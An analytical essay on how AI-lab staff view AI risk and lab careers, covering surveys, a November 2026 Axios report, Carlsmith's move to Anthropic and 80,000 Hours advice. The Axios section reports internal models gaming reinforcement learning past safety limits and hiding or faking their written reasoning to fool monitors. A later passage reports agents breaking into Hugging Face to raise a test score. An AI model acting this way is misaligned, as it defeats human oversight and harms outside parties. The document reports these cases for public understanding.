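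Some of the worries are about safety as well as jobs. An engineer needs programming skill to check the code Claude writes, but loses practice when Claude does the programming. One employee worried much more about this than about their own prospects, because it could leave them unable to use AI safely on work that mattered. If that happens across a whole company, fewer and fewer of its employees will be able to spot mistakes in code that helps train the next model.

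Anthropic published the remarks without names, but the answers were not anonymous to the company, which warned that staff might have exaggerated how useful Claude was. The gloomy answers are probably sincere, because an employee has little to gain from telling his employer that its main product will make him irrelevant. It is harder to tell how common they were. Sixty-eight people answered a notice in the company's internal chat, another 64 answered direct messages to 207 colleagues, and the company interviewed the first 53 who responded. It reported what "some" and "many" said about their futures, without percentages. The subject was work, so the results do not show what the same engineers thought about extinction or regulation.

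### The Axios report of November 2026

The most recent and most alarming of these accounts is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which Mills (2026) wrote for the news outlet Axios on 24 November 2026. Mills reported, from more than two dozen sources who knew about the companies' internal debates, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely.

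The sources said both companies had models far more powerful than anything they had released, and that recent progress in mathematics, science, hacking and AI research had shocked researchers. (A mathematician at Anthropic had used one such model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.) In internal tests, the models had become difficult and sometimes impossible to contain or control.

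Mills gives two technical reasons. The first is that more capable models are better at cheating in reinforcement learning, including by getting round safety restrictions to raise their score. The second is that researchers have relied on monitors to catch dangerous plans in the reasoning that models write out before they act, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models show less of that reasoning. Some have hidden it entirely or written a misleading version that gets past the monitor. In that case the monitor is worse than useless, because it gives people confidence in a model that is deceiving them.

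Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, but others were not convinced and said the companies should stop training new models entirely. The Axios headline, which described the models as "too powerful to ever release", fits the second group's view much better than the first's.

One researcher told Mills that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If so, better monitoring will help only for a while, and the case for stopping is strong. Someone who thinks the problem can be fixed has to believe either that training can make a model honest or that people can build monitors that keep up with it. Mills reports that researchers have not yet found a technical solution. Both camps could accept that, because their disagreement is over whether one will be found in time.

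People inside and outside the companies were also debating a compromise where the labs would keep their best models for internal use and sell only more limited products based on them. This would keep the models away from criminals, but it would not help much if the main danger is the model itself. Unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. Researchers also warned of risks from testing and using such models internally, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. In the 2023 survey, the statement that labs should treat internal deployment much like external deployment came 45th out of 50, with an average rating of 1.0, though it would probably rank higher now.

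Employees and researchers told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow down its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security work. Neither company disputes, in the replies Mills quotes, that employees hold these views. Anthropic comes close to agreeing with those who think the internal-only compromise is inadequate, though its reply is far from a promise to stop training.

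### How many is "many"?

"Many employees" can't be turned into a percentage. A reporter could fairly use the phrase for 300 worried people or for 6,000. If the two companies employed, say, 10,000 people between them, those would be 3 percent and 60 percent of the staff. Mills does not say how many of the sources work at either company, and some work at neither. The sources described their colleagues' opinions as well as their own, so several may have had the same worried team in mind.

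The sources were also not a random sample. A journalist writing about an internal debate looks for people who take part in it, and an engineer who thinks everything is fine has little reason to talk to her. Still, more than two dozen people are unlikely to have invented the same debate. The report is good evidence that people inside both companies were seriously arguing about stopping, but very poor evidence of which side was larger.

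It is also hard to say when opinion changed. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* cites the commentator Andrew Curran, who wrote that attitudes among the people he knew at labs had begun to shift in June, but that is only his impression of his acquaintances. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly. A hearing would put names to some of these opinions, but only those of employees willing to give up their anonymity.

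### An anonymous survey, without results so far

In a more systematic attempt to survey lab staff, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to fill in a five-minute questionnaire with an optional ten-minute extension. The questions cover which concerns staff might raise, how their companies evaluate them, which channels exist for reporting them, and what stops people from speaking up. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer. AIWI advises them to use a personal device and network, and promises not to record IP addresses.

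Anonymity makes it hard to keep impostors out of the survey. To screen them out, AIWI recruits through channels it can vouch for, asks trivia that only insiders should know, looks for odd patterns in how people move through the survey, and deletes answers that contradict each other. These checks should stop most pranksters, but a former employee could probably pass them. AIWI also promises to collect no metadata, but says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This monitoring may be harmless, but a nervous employee would want to know what it involves.

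Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey, but AIWI isn't a neutral pollster, because it lobbies AI companies in public and in private to be open about their whistleblowing systems, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes. It also lists a Coventry scholar among its campaign partners. Employees who have had a bad experience of raising concerns are also more likely to spend fifteen minutes on the survey. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be public yet. They should be more useful for learning what goes wrong when employees raise concerns than for estimating how many employees have them.

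There seems to be no representative survey of lab staff on risk or regulation. A sample of 400 randomly chosen employees would be enough, because if they all answered, the result would usually be within five percentage points of the true figure. But the names would have to come from a complete staff list, which only the companies have, and employees would have to trust that their employer could not see their answers. Most of those chosen would also have to reply. When Anthropic messaged its own staff directly about their use of Claude, a less sensitive subject, 31 percent replied.

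## Reasons for and against doing safety work inside a lab

Some safety researchers have publicly explained why they work for companies they consider dangerous. Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) is one of the fullest explanations. Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in November 2025 after nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. His job there was largely to work out how worried people should be about advanced AI.

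He was very worried by then. He thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's entire future, and a serious chance that Anthropic will cause the disaster or play an important part in it. He also thinks nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The best plan he knows of is to get lucky or to have weaker AIs solve the problem, in a hurry and with no chance to learn from a fatal mistake. He believes a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company try to build it.

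Carlsmith can consistently hold that nobody should be building superintelligence yet, that Anthropic would do no good by shutting down while its rivals carried on, and that he personally should work there, although one reader said he had given "a full justification for not working at Anthropic". He thinks the company probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also says this doesn't settle whether to work there. By default, employees strengthen whatever their employer is doing, which is a good reason to avoid harmful employers, but someone whose own work counteracts the harm may still do good at a company that makes the world worse.

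### What insiders can do that outsiders can't

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) is a widely read guide to this choice from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and grew out of effective altruism. One of its main arguments for joining is that lab staff can work with stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues. This advantage has probably grown since 2023. If the insiders who spoke to Axios in November 2026 were right, the most worrying behaviour now occurs in models that nobody outside the companies can examine.

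Lab researchers can also get their methods into systems that people use. An academic who invents a better way to detect deception by a model has to persuade a company to adopt it, which is much easier for someone who works near the training team. One expert in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* thinks safety researchers do much of their good by influencing the people around them rather than through their research.

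Carlsmith went to Anthropic to help write the constitution of its model Claude, a document setting out how the company wants the model to think and behave. He acknowledges a strong argument that this work matters little for extinction risk. If a model kills everyone, it will most likely do so by disobeying its instructions. It is easy to tell an AI not to take over the world, but better instructions don't help if the model ignores them.

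He gives this argument some weight but has several replies. A model might cause a disaster while obeying its instructions, just as King Midas starved after getting exactly what he asked for. There is also a large grey area between obedience and open defiance, and the content of the instructions may affect how easy it is to train a model to follow them. The document also matters for dangers other than disobedience, since it can include an instruction to refuse when a powerful person asks for help with a coup. These replies show that the work could be useful, but not that it addresses the largest part of the risk, and he doesn't claim that it does.

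He also wanted to see the inside of a company he had been writing about from outside for years. He was finishing a series of essays on how to solve alignment, and wanted the people who might have to carry out his plan to tell him what it had missed. This is a good reason for a trial period, even for somebody who doubts the job is worth doing.

But being an employee doesn't guarantee access. Labs worry about leaks and may keep their most sensitive findings to a few senior people, so a new recruit may learn less than she hoped. If she does discover something important, her contract may forbid her to tell anyone outside.

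### Influence on the company

The case for working inside a lab to influence it depends on what the lab would do with good advice. Carlsmith says a leading AI company is unusually well placed to study frightening behaviour in its own models and publish the results, set good standards for the industry, support sensible regulation, and raise the alarm at the right time. Many of these actions would help restrain AI development, so he doesn't accept that people who want restraint must work outside the labs.

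But he is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing such things when they would cripple its business. This is a large concession, because the most valuable actions may well be the expensive ones. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. A commenter asked whether investors would just replace Amodei with someone who would maximise profits. The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 is little evidence either way, since the company's shares went up.

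An ordinary employee has much less influence than a chief executive. 80,000 Hours listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to safety among the main advantages of working there in its 2023 advice. The following year it dropped this from the list and advised readers not to make influence a big reason for joining. It still thought staff could act as part of a company's conscience, but warned that arguing badly for caution can convince colleagues that the case for it is weak. One of its anonymous experts recommended spending at least 95 percent of working time on doing the job well, because managers listen to their best people.

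An employee can also influence a company by resigning in protest or going to the press, but usually only once. They may waste that chance if they act early on weak evidence, or act too late if they wait for proof.

A more recent page, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, tells lab employees that they have rare influence that "may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI. Employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, who led governance work there, became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a policy researcher, later founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote *AI 2027*, an influential report on AI's possible future. Only the employees who raised concerns were changing OpenAI from within. Leung and Kokotajlo had left, so their careers are better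 evidence that a lab job helps people do useful work afterwards.

### How the career advice changed

The guide's two main versions, from June 2023 and August 2024, both give the overall recommendation "it's complicated", but the advice in the 2024 version is considerably more cautious.

80,000 Hours thought in 2023 that speeding up AI was probably harmful overall, but that many jobs advancing capabilities, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. It advised readers against a fairly short list of jobs unless they felt "awesome" about the lab. These included marketing, fundraising and making the training of very large models more efficient. It described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as reasonably inclined towards safety and did not choose between them.

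80,000 Hours said by August 2024 that the vast majority of lab jobs mainly make the company more successful and bring powerful AI closer. Its list of jobs to avoid now included design, human resources, sales and operations, with the same exception for a lab the reader trusts. It still recommended some jobs in safety research, governance and information security, because a person can do useful work in them even if the company as a whole is making things more dangerous.

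It had also become more worried about OpenAI. The company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, and he returned within days after employees threatened to leave. In spring 2024 several senior people left the superalignment team, which was working on how to control AI much more capable than people, and complained of a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of its computing power but reportedly had not given the team access to it. After the resignations, OpenAI dissolved the team.

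The newer guide also covers alternatives in more detail. Government institutes, universities and nonprofits such as METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, had grown enough that people could often build a career in AI safety without joining a lab.

80,000 Hours discloses its ties to people in AI. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, where Carlsmith used to work. Holden Karnofsky, one of Coefficient Giving's founders, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. These ties don't seem to have made the guide favour Anthropic, since it tells people to avoid most jobs there. The bigger problem is that the guide is out of date. In September 2026 it still described the leading companies as they were in summer 2024, before models had broken into anyone's systems.

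### Eleven anonymous answers

While preparing the original guide, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should be open to jobs that also advance capabilities, and 11 answered. Because the question was about capabilities jobs, someone could answer no and still support people joining a lab's safety team.

On a rough count, four respondents were broadly in favour, four were broadly against, and three thought it depended on the work or on precautions. The organisers deliberately chose people with a range of views, so the numbers mean little and the reasons are more useful.

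The most optimistic respondents thought one person makes little difference to the speed of AI. One pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended the NeurIPS conference in 2021. If advanced AI were ten years away and every author contributed equally, one more would bring it forward by about 15 hours. The respondent thought the skills and influence a safety-minded person could gain in return were worth far more.

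The argument's weak point is its assumption that everybody contributes equally. Another respondent said that a few top researchers account for much of the progress, and labs presumably try to hire those people. Also, if one more person hardly matters to capabilities because the field is crowded, one more may not matter much to safety either, though one person probably counts for more there because the field is smaller.

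A pessimist among the eleven gave a numerical example of why the speed of AI progress matters. Suppose a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without AGI (AI that can do most of what people can) and 10 years with it, and somebody destroys the world 5 years after AGI arrives. Working at a steady rate, researchers would solve half the problem in those 5 years, and would need 10 years before AGI to solve the other half. If AGI arrived in 8 years instead of 10, they would be 90 percent finished when the world ended.

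This respondent advised against advancing capabilities, and in favour of doing it privately if it was unavoidable. Another pessimist also insisted on secrecy, and said that those who had to take a job should choose a company that wasn't pushing the frontier. But a respondent near the middle said you can learn little about whether work is harmful from whether it looks like capabilities work. They would mainly avoid publishing ways to train large models more efficiently.

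One of the optimists had a different test. They thought the risk depends mostly on whether the few leading labs trust each other enough to agree on rules and enforce them. In their view, a capabilities job would be worthwhile if the employee, without deceiving anyone, reduced by one percentage point the chance that one lab assigns to another betraying it. A tenth of a point might be too little. It is hard to see how anyone could tell whether they had achieved this, and the respondent said that people who can't judge such things should stay out of capabilities research.

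### Does safety work help to sell the product?

Critics of lab employment argue that a safety job may serve the company's purposes better than the employee's. Training on human feedback made chatbots easier to sell, and other safety work could have similar effects. Engineers can train models to score well on a test for dangerous abilities, and a researcher who learns how a model works may also learn how to make it cheaper. The company can cite even research with no commercial use when politicians ask whether it is being responsible.

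A commenter on the 2023 guide by 80,000 Hours complained that effective altruists had already done a great deal to make AI companies look safe. He compared the guide to advice on joining the Manhattan Project after a physicist had calculated a 10 percent chance that the first bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Someone replied on behalf of the guide that a careful AI project could substantially reduce the danger, which was not true of the bomb. That distinction is fair if such a project exists, but it doesn't justify a researcher's work at a lab she thinks is careless.

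Her better reply is that a technique can speed AI up and still reduce risk overall. 80,000 Hours guesses that this is true of a lot of alignment research, but concedes that people strongly disagree about which research. It also argues that slowing down has its own risks, because if chips keep getting more plentiful while other research stalls, later progress may come in a sudden jump that leaves society less time to adapt.

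By 2026 reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, had become a large part of how labs make models more capable. Somebody who improves that stage of training for safety reasons therefore does more to advance capabilities than the 2024 guide implies when it suggests that work done after pretraining contributes relatively little to the next generation of models.

Commercial pressure could also affect which safety problems researchers study. To examine this, Delaney and colleagues considered whether each type of research would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful. Most of the four largest categories in their count have clear commercial benefits. Better use of human feedback makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to insult people, and a more robust model can do jobs where mistakes are expensive.

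Most of the neglected topics had less commercial appeal. Three papers were about power-seeking, the possible tendency of AI systems to gather money or influence as a means to other goals. Preventing it might make AI less valuable, because customers want agents that pursue their goals persistently. Two papers were about replacing today's methods with fundamentally safer ones, a long and uncertain project. None was mainly about accidents caused by several AI systems interacting, where it may be unclear whose product is to blame.

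This pattern would be expected if incentives steered the research, but it has other possible explanations. Power-seeking is difficult to study in models that show very little of it, as models did in 2022. Interpretability came second despite having only indirect commercial benefits, and Anthropic produced roughly two thirds of those papers, which Delaney and colleagues suggest may reflect the company's history and values. Delaney and colleagues also both counted the papers and judged the incentives, and with three kinds of incentive to choose from, it is easy to find one that fits.

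The study's predictions are a fairer test, and the results were mixed. It predicted that companies would take up control, which means containing models that a developer doesn't trust, if outsiders showed it was promising. It also predicted that companies in general would go on neglecting research on deliberately misbehaving models, which could alarm the public and make a firm more likely to be found negligent if it knew about a danger and an accident followed. Labs had taken up both by August 2026, though the study had noted that Anthropic might persist with misbehaving models against its commercial interests.

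A comparison with universities and nonprofits would be more informative. If researchers there, who have no commercial product to sell, studied the same topics in the same proportions, company incentives would explain very little about the labs' choice of topics.

### Pay, colleagues and reassignment

Several of the experts in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* worried more about how a lab would change an employee than about the employee's effect on the lab. One imagined a person who joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, makes friends with AI researchers, comes to admire the systems, and ends up agreeing that the risk is overblown, without hearing any argument that would have convinced them at the start. Another had noticed that people at labs tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, and put much of this down to wishful thinking and conformity.

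This observation is hard to interpret, because people who already think alignment is easy will be more willing to join. Not all lab employees become complacent, as Hubinger's and Marks's public statements show. The experts suggest keeping friends who worry about AI, continuing to read their work, and perhaps alternating between labs and other employers, which is sensible whether or not lab work makes people complacent.

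Pay can also make it harder to leave a lab. Labs pay very well, usually partly in shares that staff earn gradually, so people who leave early give up shares they would have earned. 80,000 Hours says this leads some people to stay longer than they think they should. It also says that governments and independent testers may hesitate to hire someone who still has a financial stake in a lab. The 2023 version of its advice recommended keeping enough savings to live on for 6 to 12 months.

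Carlsmith took several precautions. He had already set out many of his views in public, which makes it easier for others to notice if his views drift. He planned to keep in touch with people who disagree with Anthropic, and to live so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose their value. But he didn't promise never to change his mind, since his colleagues might turn out to be right.

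A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why Carlsmith was comfortable taking shares at all. Someone whose work bears on whether a model is safe should not lose a lot of money by concluding that it isn't. Carlsmith largely concedes the point in a footnote, saying that people with influence over a lab's safety decisions can directly affect the trade-off between safety and the value of their own shares. He already held shares in other AI companies, as many people with pensions do, but such shareholders could not have affected those companies' decisions. Refusing the shares, or committing in advance to give them away, would have been a stronger precaution than living modestly.

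A researcher may also become less free to speak. Carlsmith negotiated what he could publish before he joined Anthropic. The company has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write about AI in general without permission if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He keeps the communications staff informally updated about what he plans to write. He accepts that social pressure could still restrain him, and says he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. A well-known writer can probably get better terms than a junior engineer.

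A safety researcher's job can also change after she takes it. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing jobs to try for other roles, and it advises employees to watch for managers guiding them towards work that seems harmful. A whole team can disappear, as the superalignment team did. But when Anthropic reassigned staff in 2026, it moved many of them towards safety.

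The standard answer to all these worries is to be ready to quit. This works best against sudden changes. If an employee's opinions, spending and duties all shift a little each year, leaving may never seem necessary.

Carlsmith has a weaker answer to the objection that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI safety. If they all work in one place, they may start to think alike and hesitate to criticise their employer, and other organisations go without them. He accepts that he adds to the problem, but argues that his particular job is better done at Anthropic and that the concentration has some benefits, such as more colleagues with a similar focus.

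### If somebody else would take the job

80,000 Hours gives little weight to the common argument that taking a lab job is fine because somebody else would do it anyway. A company that offers you a job presumably thinks you will do it better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. Labs are also short of talented people, so an extra applicant probably means more work gets done. There is also a strong common-sense case against doing something harmful yourself, even if it would happen without you.

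A more promising version is that the next candidate would be less careful. To see when this helps, suppose that a lab offers a researcher a safety job. Her net effect is:

N = B(1 − x) − H(1 − y)

B is the risk that her safety work removes, and H is the risk she adds by speeding up the lab. Somebody else might take the job if she turned it down, so x and y are the shares of B and H that would have come about without her. N is the net reduction in risk from her taking the job, so if N is positive, the world is safer because she took it.

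All the numbers in this table are invented. One unit of risk is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe.

| Case | B | H | x | y | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 10 | 6 | 50% | 50% | +2 |
| She is easier to replace in every way | 10 | 6 | 90% | 90% | +0.4 |
| The next candidate is nearly as good at safety | 10 | 6 | 80% | 50% | −1 |
| Her methods mostly fail on stronger models | 4 | 6 | 50% | 50% | −1 |
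| Her work makes the product much easier to sell | 10 | 15 | 50% | 50% | −2.5 |
| The next candidate is careless | 10 | 6 | 50% | 150% | +8 |

Under the starting assumptions, she removes 5 units of risk and adds 3, compared with what would happen if she didn't take the job. If she is equally replaceable in both respects (x equals y), the fact that somebody else would do the job makes her net effect smaller but doesn't change whether it is good or harmful.

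Whether her net effect is good or harmful can change if the next candidate differs from her more in safety benefit than in speed-up, or the reverse. In this example, she does harm if that person would have achieved more than 70 percent of her safety benefit while causing only half of her speed-up. This could happen to a brilliant engineer who is only an average safety researcher. If the next candidate would speed the lab up more than she would (y above 100 percent), taking the job does good by keeping that person out of it, but only if they don't get a similar job elsewhere.

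Much of the disagreement about lab jobs is about B and H. Some critics think current safety research doesn't address the hard part of controlling superintelligence, so they would set B close to zero. Almost any speed-up would then make the job harmful. People who think getting AI slightly sooner does little harm would set H close to zero, which means almost any useful safety work justifies the job. Nobody has measured either quantity, and reasonable guesses differ by far more than the numbers in the table do.

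A positive answer doesn't mean she should accept. If she could remove 3 units of risk at a nonprofit, after allowing for who else might work there, the nonprofit would be a better choice than the lab, where she removes 2 units in the starting case. Carlsmith says that if he leaves Anthropic, it will most likely be because he could do better work elsewhere, not because he has decided that working for an AI company is wrong.

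## Why people build more capable systems

An engineer who makes the next model more powerful can't argue, as Carlsmith can, that her own job makes Anthropic less dangerous. If she worries about AI, she needs some other reason for doing this work. Builders have publicly given quite a few reasons. Nobody knows how common each one is among lab staff, and most people probably have several.

### Medicine and growth

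Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is one of the best-known accounts of what builders hope for. He describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone on a task for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks it could fit a century of progress into five to ten years, help cure most diseases and speed up growth in poor countries, though spreading the gains fairly would take deliberate effort.

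He doesn't think intelligence is enough by itself. Cells grow at their own speed, good data is scarce, and clinical trials take years. But he estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as genome sequencing, and that these arguably account for more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. One reason is that a tiny number of people make them, often repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Another is that many could have been made earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it.

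This is suggestive, but people who make several discoveries may also have better-funded laboratories. And ten times as many tools won't produce ten times as many medicines if each medicine still needs a long trial.

Somebody who only wanted cures could also build specialised systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its makers a Nobel Prize. Amodei answers that the large gains will come from AI that does everything a biologist does, including designing and running experiments.

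He also writes that many of AI's benefits seem inevitable because market forces are driving them. If so, a capabilities researcher mostly makes cures arrive sooner, which could still matter a great deal. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent a third of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 20 million more deaths, or about 0.25 percent of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. Someone who puts that risk at 10 percent, as Hubinger roughly does, would favour the delay if it removed more than a fortieth of the risk. At a risk of one in a thousand, even removing all of it would not justify the delay, so someone with that estimate would have reason to favour speed. Counting future generations would favour delay much more strongly. The medical argument for speed therefore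 depends on thinking either that the risk is very low or that people would waste the extra time.

### Curiosity

In 2015 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Google, why he did research that he expected governments to misuse. According to the New Yorker, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

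If curiosity is a strong motive, people should have done this work before it paid well, and many did. But we can't infer much from this about those who joined after the boom began. Curiosity also doesn't explain why someone would choose capabilities over safety. In 2023 a Vox reporter watched Hubinger plan a version of Claude whose secret goal was to say "paperclip" as often as possible (*The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*). He wanted to know whether ordinary training on human feedback would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and former physics professor, said it would be interesting if the training failed, and also interesting if it always worked. A curious researcher can be happy working on capabilities or safety, but she will want the strongest models for both, and only a few companies have them.

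### Pay and shares

In 2025 Meta was reportedly offering some AI researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused to match these offers because he thought it unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. At least two Anthropic engineers reportedly left for Meta, while several others turned Meta down. Amodei said Meta was trying to buy "something that cannot be bought", meaning commitment to the mission.

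The retention figures support him only weakly. SignalFire, an investment firm, found that 80 percent of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. If Anthropic's reputation for safety were what kept people there, one would expect a bigger gap between it and DeepMind. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI, but said some movement towards a fashionable new start-up was to be expected.

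By autumn 2026, Anthropic's base salaries for staff software engineers ranged from $350,000 to $850,000, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. The "hundreds" in that headline is an estimate, because the company's filing did not disclose individual employees' holdings. Taxes and restrictions on selling also affect how much employees can collect. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that the company was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. At the end of November it was worth about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

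The employees who turned Meta down may have done so out of conviction, but they also gained a great deal financially. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, about a seventh of its value in late November 2026. The decision to stay therefore doesn't show whether an employee believed in the mission, expected the share price to rise, or both, as was no doubt true of many.

Anthropic has apparently tried to separate the two when hiring. It reportedly asks candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Anyone who wants the job can guess the right answer. (One person claiming to be a candidate wrote anonymously that they would not be happy.)

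The seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic shares. Fore puts Amodei's net worth at $13.6 billion in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. If nearly all of that is Anthropic stock, he would keep about $2.7 billion. The pledge is good evidence that he doesn't want as much money as possible, but it doesn't show whether he would do the job for an ordinary salary. We would learn more about employees' motives by seeing who stays after selling their shares or takes a large pay cut to do similar work elsewhere. Even then, people might stay because they like their colleagues or find the work interesting.

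### China

Amodei's argument that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first is common among American AI builders. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a fear in labs and in Washington that China would take the lead if only America slowed down.

This is a reason for some American company to stay ahead of China, but which company does so doesn't much matter. The argument can justify Anthropic racing against OpenAI only if their rivalry speeds up American AI development overall. It also leaves room for short delays. If American companies are six to twelve months ahead, as Amodei estimates, a six-week delay by all of them would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of their lead.

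People who are mainly worried about China should also want to keep advanced chips out of China. Amodei does, and he also supports safety talks with Beijing. That is some evidence that he means what he says, although export controls also hold back Anthropic's competitors.

Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, has compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could make governments tolerate catastrophic risks. People who start such work because they fear a rival can continue it for other reasons. Most of the Manhattan Project's scientists kept working after Germany, the rival they had feared, surrendered in May 1945.

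### It will happen anyway

Before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public years later, when Musk sued OpenAI. Others go further, including the founders of Mechanize, a start-up whose goal is to automate all work.

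Altman may well have been right that somebody would build the technology, but he could still have made it arrive sooner. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 made Google hurry. The belief is also partly self-fulfilling. If everyone who can build frontier models keeps going because they expect the others to, the technology will arrive only because they all believed it would.

### Builders who think the danger is exaggerated

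Some builders feel no conflict about their work because they don't believe AI threatens humanity. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that fears of such a threat were "complete B.S." He thinks language models understand too little about the physical world, and plan too badly, to reach human-level intelligence. He also thinks that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can design a system's goals with limits built in. He has left Meta to pursue human-level AI with a different design.

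In the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents apparently attacked another company just to get a better score on a test. This is evidence against the view that AI will cause trouble only if somebody gives it a lust for power. LeCun could reply that the problem comes from building agents out of language models. But he would then be conceding that the systems other labs are selling are hard to control, so he couldn't dismiss the worry as nonsense. He may still be right that such systems will never be clever enough to threaten everyone.

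His scepticism may be more common among builders than lab leaders' public statements suggest. The 14 or so industry respondents in Field's survey tended to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, though possibly few or none of them had worked at a frontier lab.

### The race argument, step by step

For builders who do believe in the danger, the race argument is probably the most important. It goes like this:

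1. Somebody will build a very powerful AI system soon, whatever this lab does.
2. The company in the lead will have a lot of influence over how that goes.
3. This lab is more careful than the rivals that would otherwise lead.
4. Taking part in the race doesn't speed it up much.
5. So this lab should try to lead.

A binding international agreement to slow down, or several years without technical progress, would undermine the claim that somebody will build such a system soon. There was no sign of either by late 2026. But the lab employees who signed the July letter evidently thought an agreement was worth trying for, so the timing depends partly on what governments do.

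Amodei has some evidence that a leading lab influences others. When somebody joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic also set an example with its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

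But Anthropic wasn't leading in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest model available. Amodei accepts that a lab can have this kind of influence without leading, though he thinks it has less. If being second or third is nearly as good, the argument supports staying close to the front but not trying to be first.

The evidence that Anthropic is more careful is mixed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, had seven outside reviewers grade nine companies on 37 indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers relied largely on what companies publish, so they may have missed private practices, good or bad. Still, these grades support a fairly strong case for keeping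 Anthropic ahead of xAI and a weak one for keeping it ahead of OpenAI.

People can also easily believe that their own lab is the careful one. This kind of belief helped create two new competitors. OpenAI's founders didn't want to leave AI to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted a company that put safety first.

The claim that taking part doesn't speed up the race is the hardest to defend. Amodei writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a television interview he compared AI progress to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and can now go 200, and suggested driving at 90, which is still 50% faster than before. METR recently found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. This doesn't show how much Anthropic speeds up anyone else, which would depend on whether rivals spent more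 or released models earlier in response to Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that some safety researchers who have broken with the company think it has pushed the whole industry closer to AI that builds its own successors.

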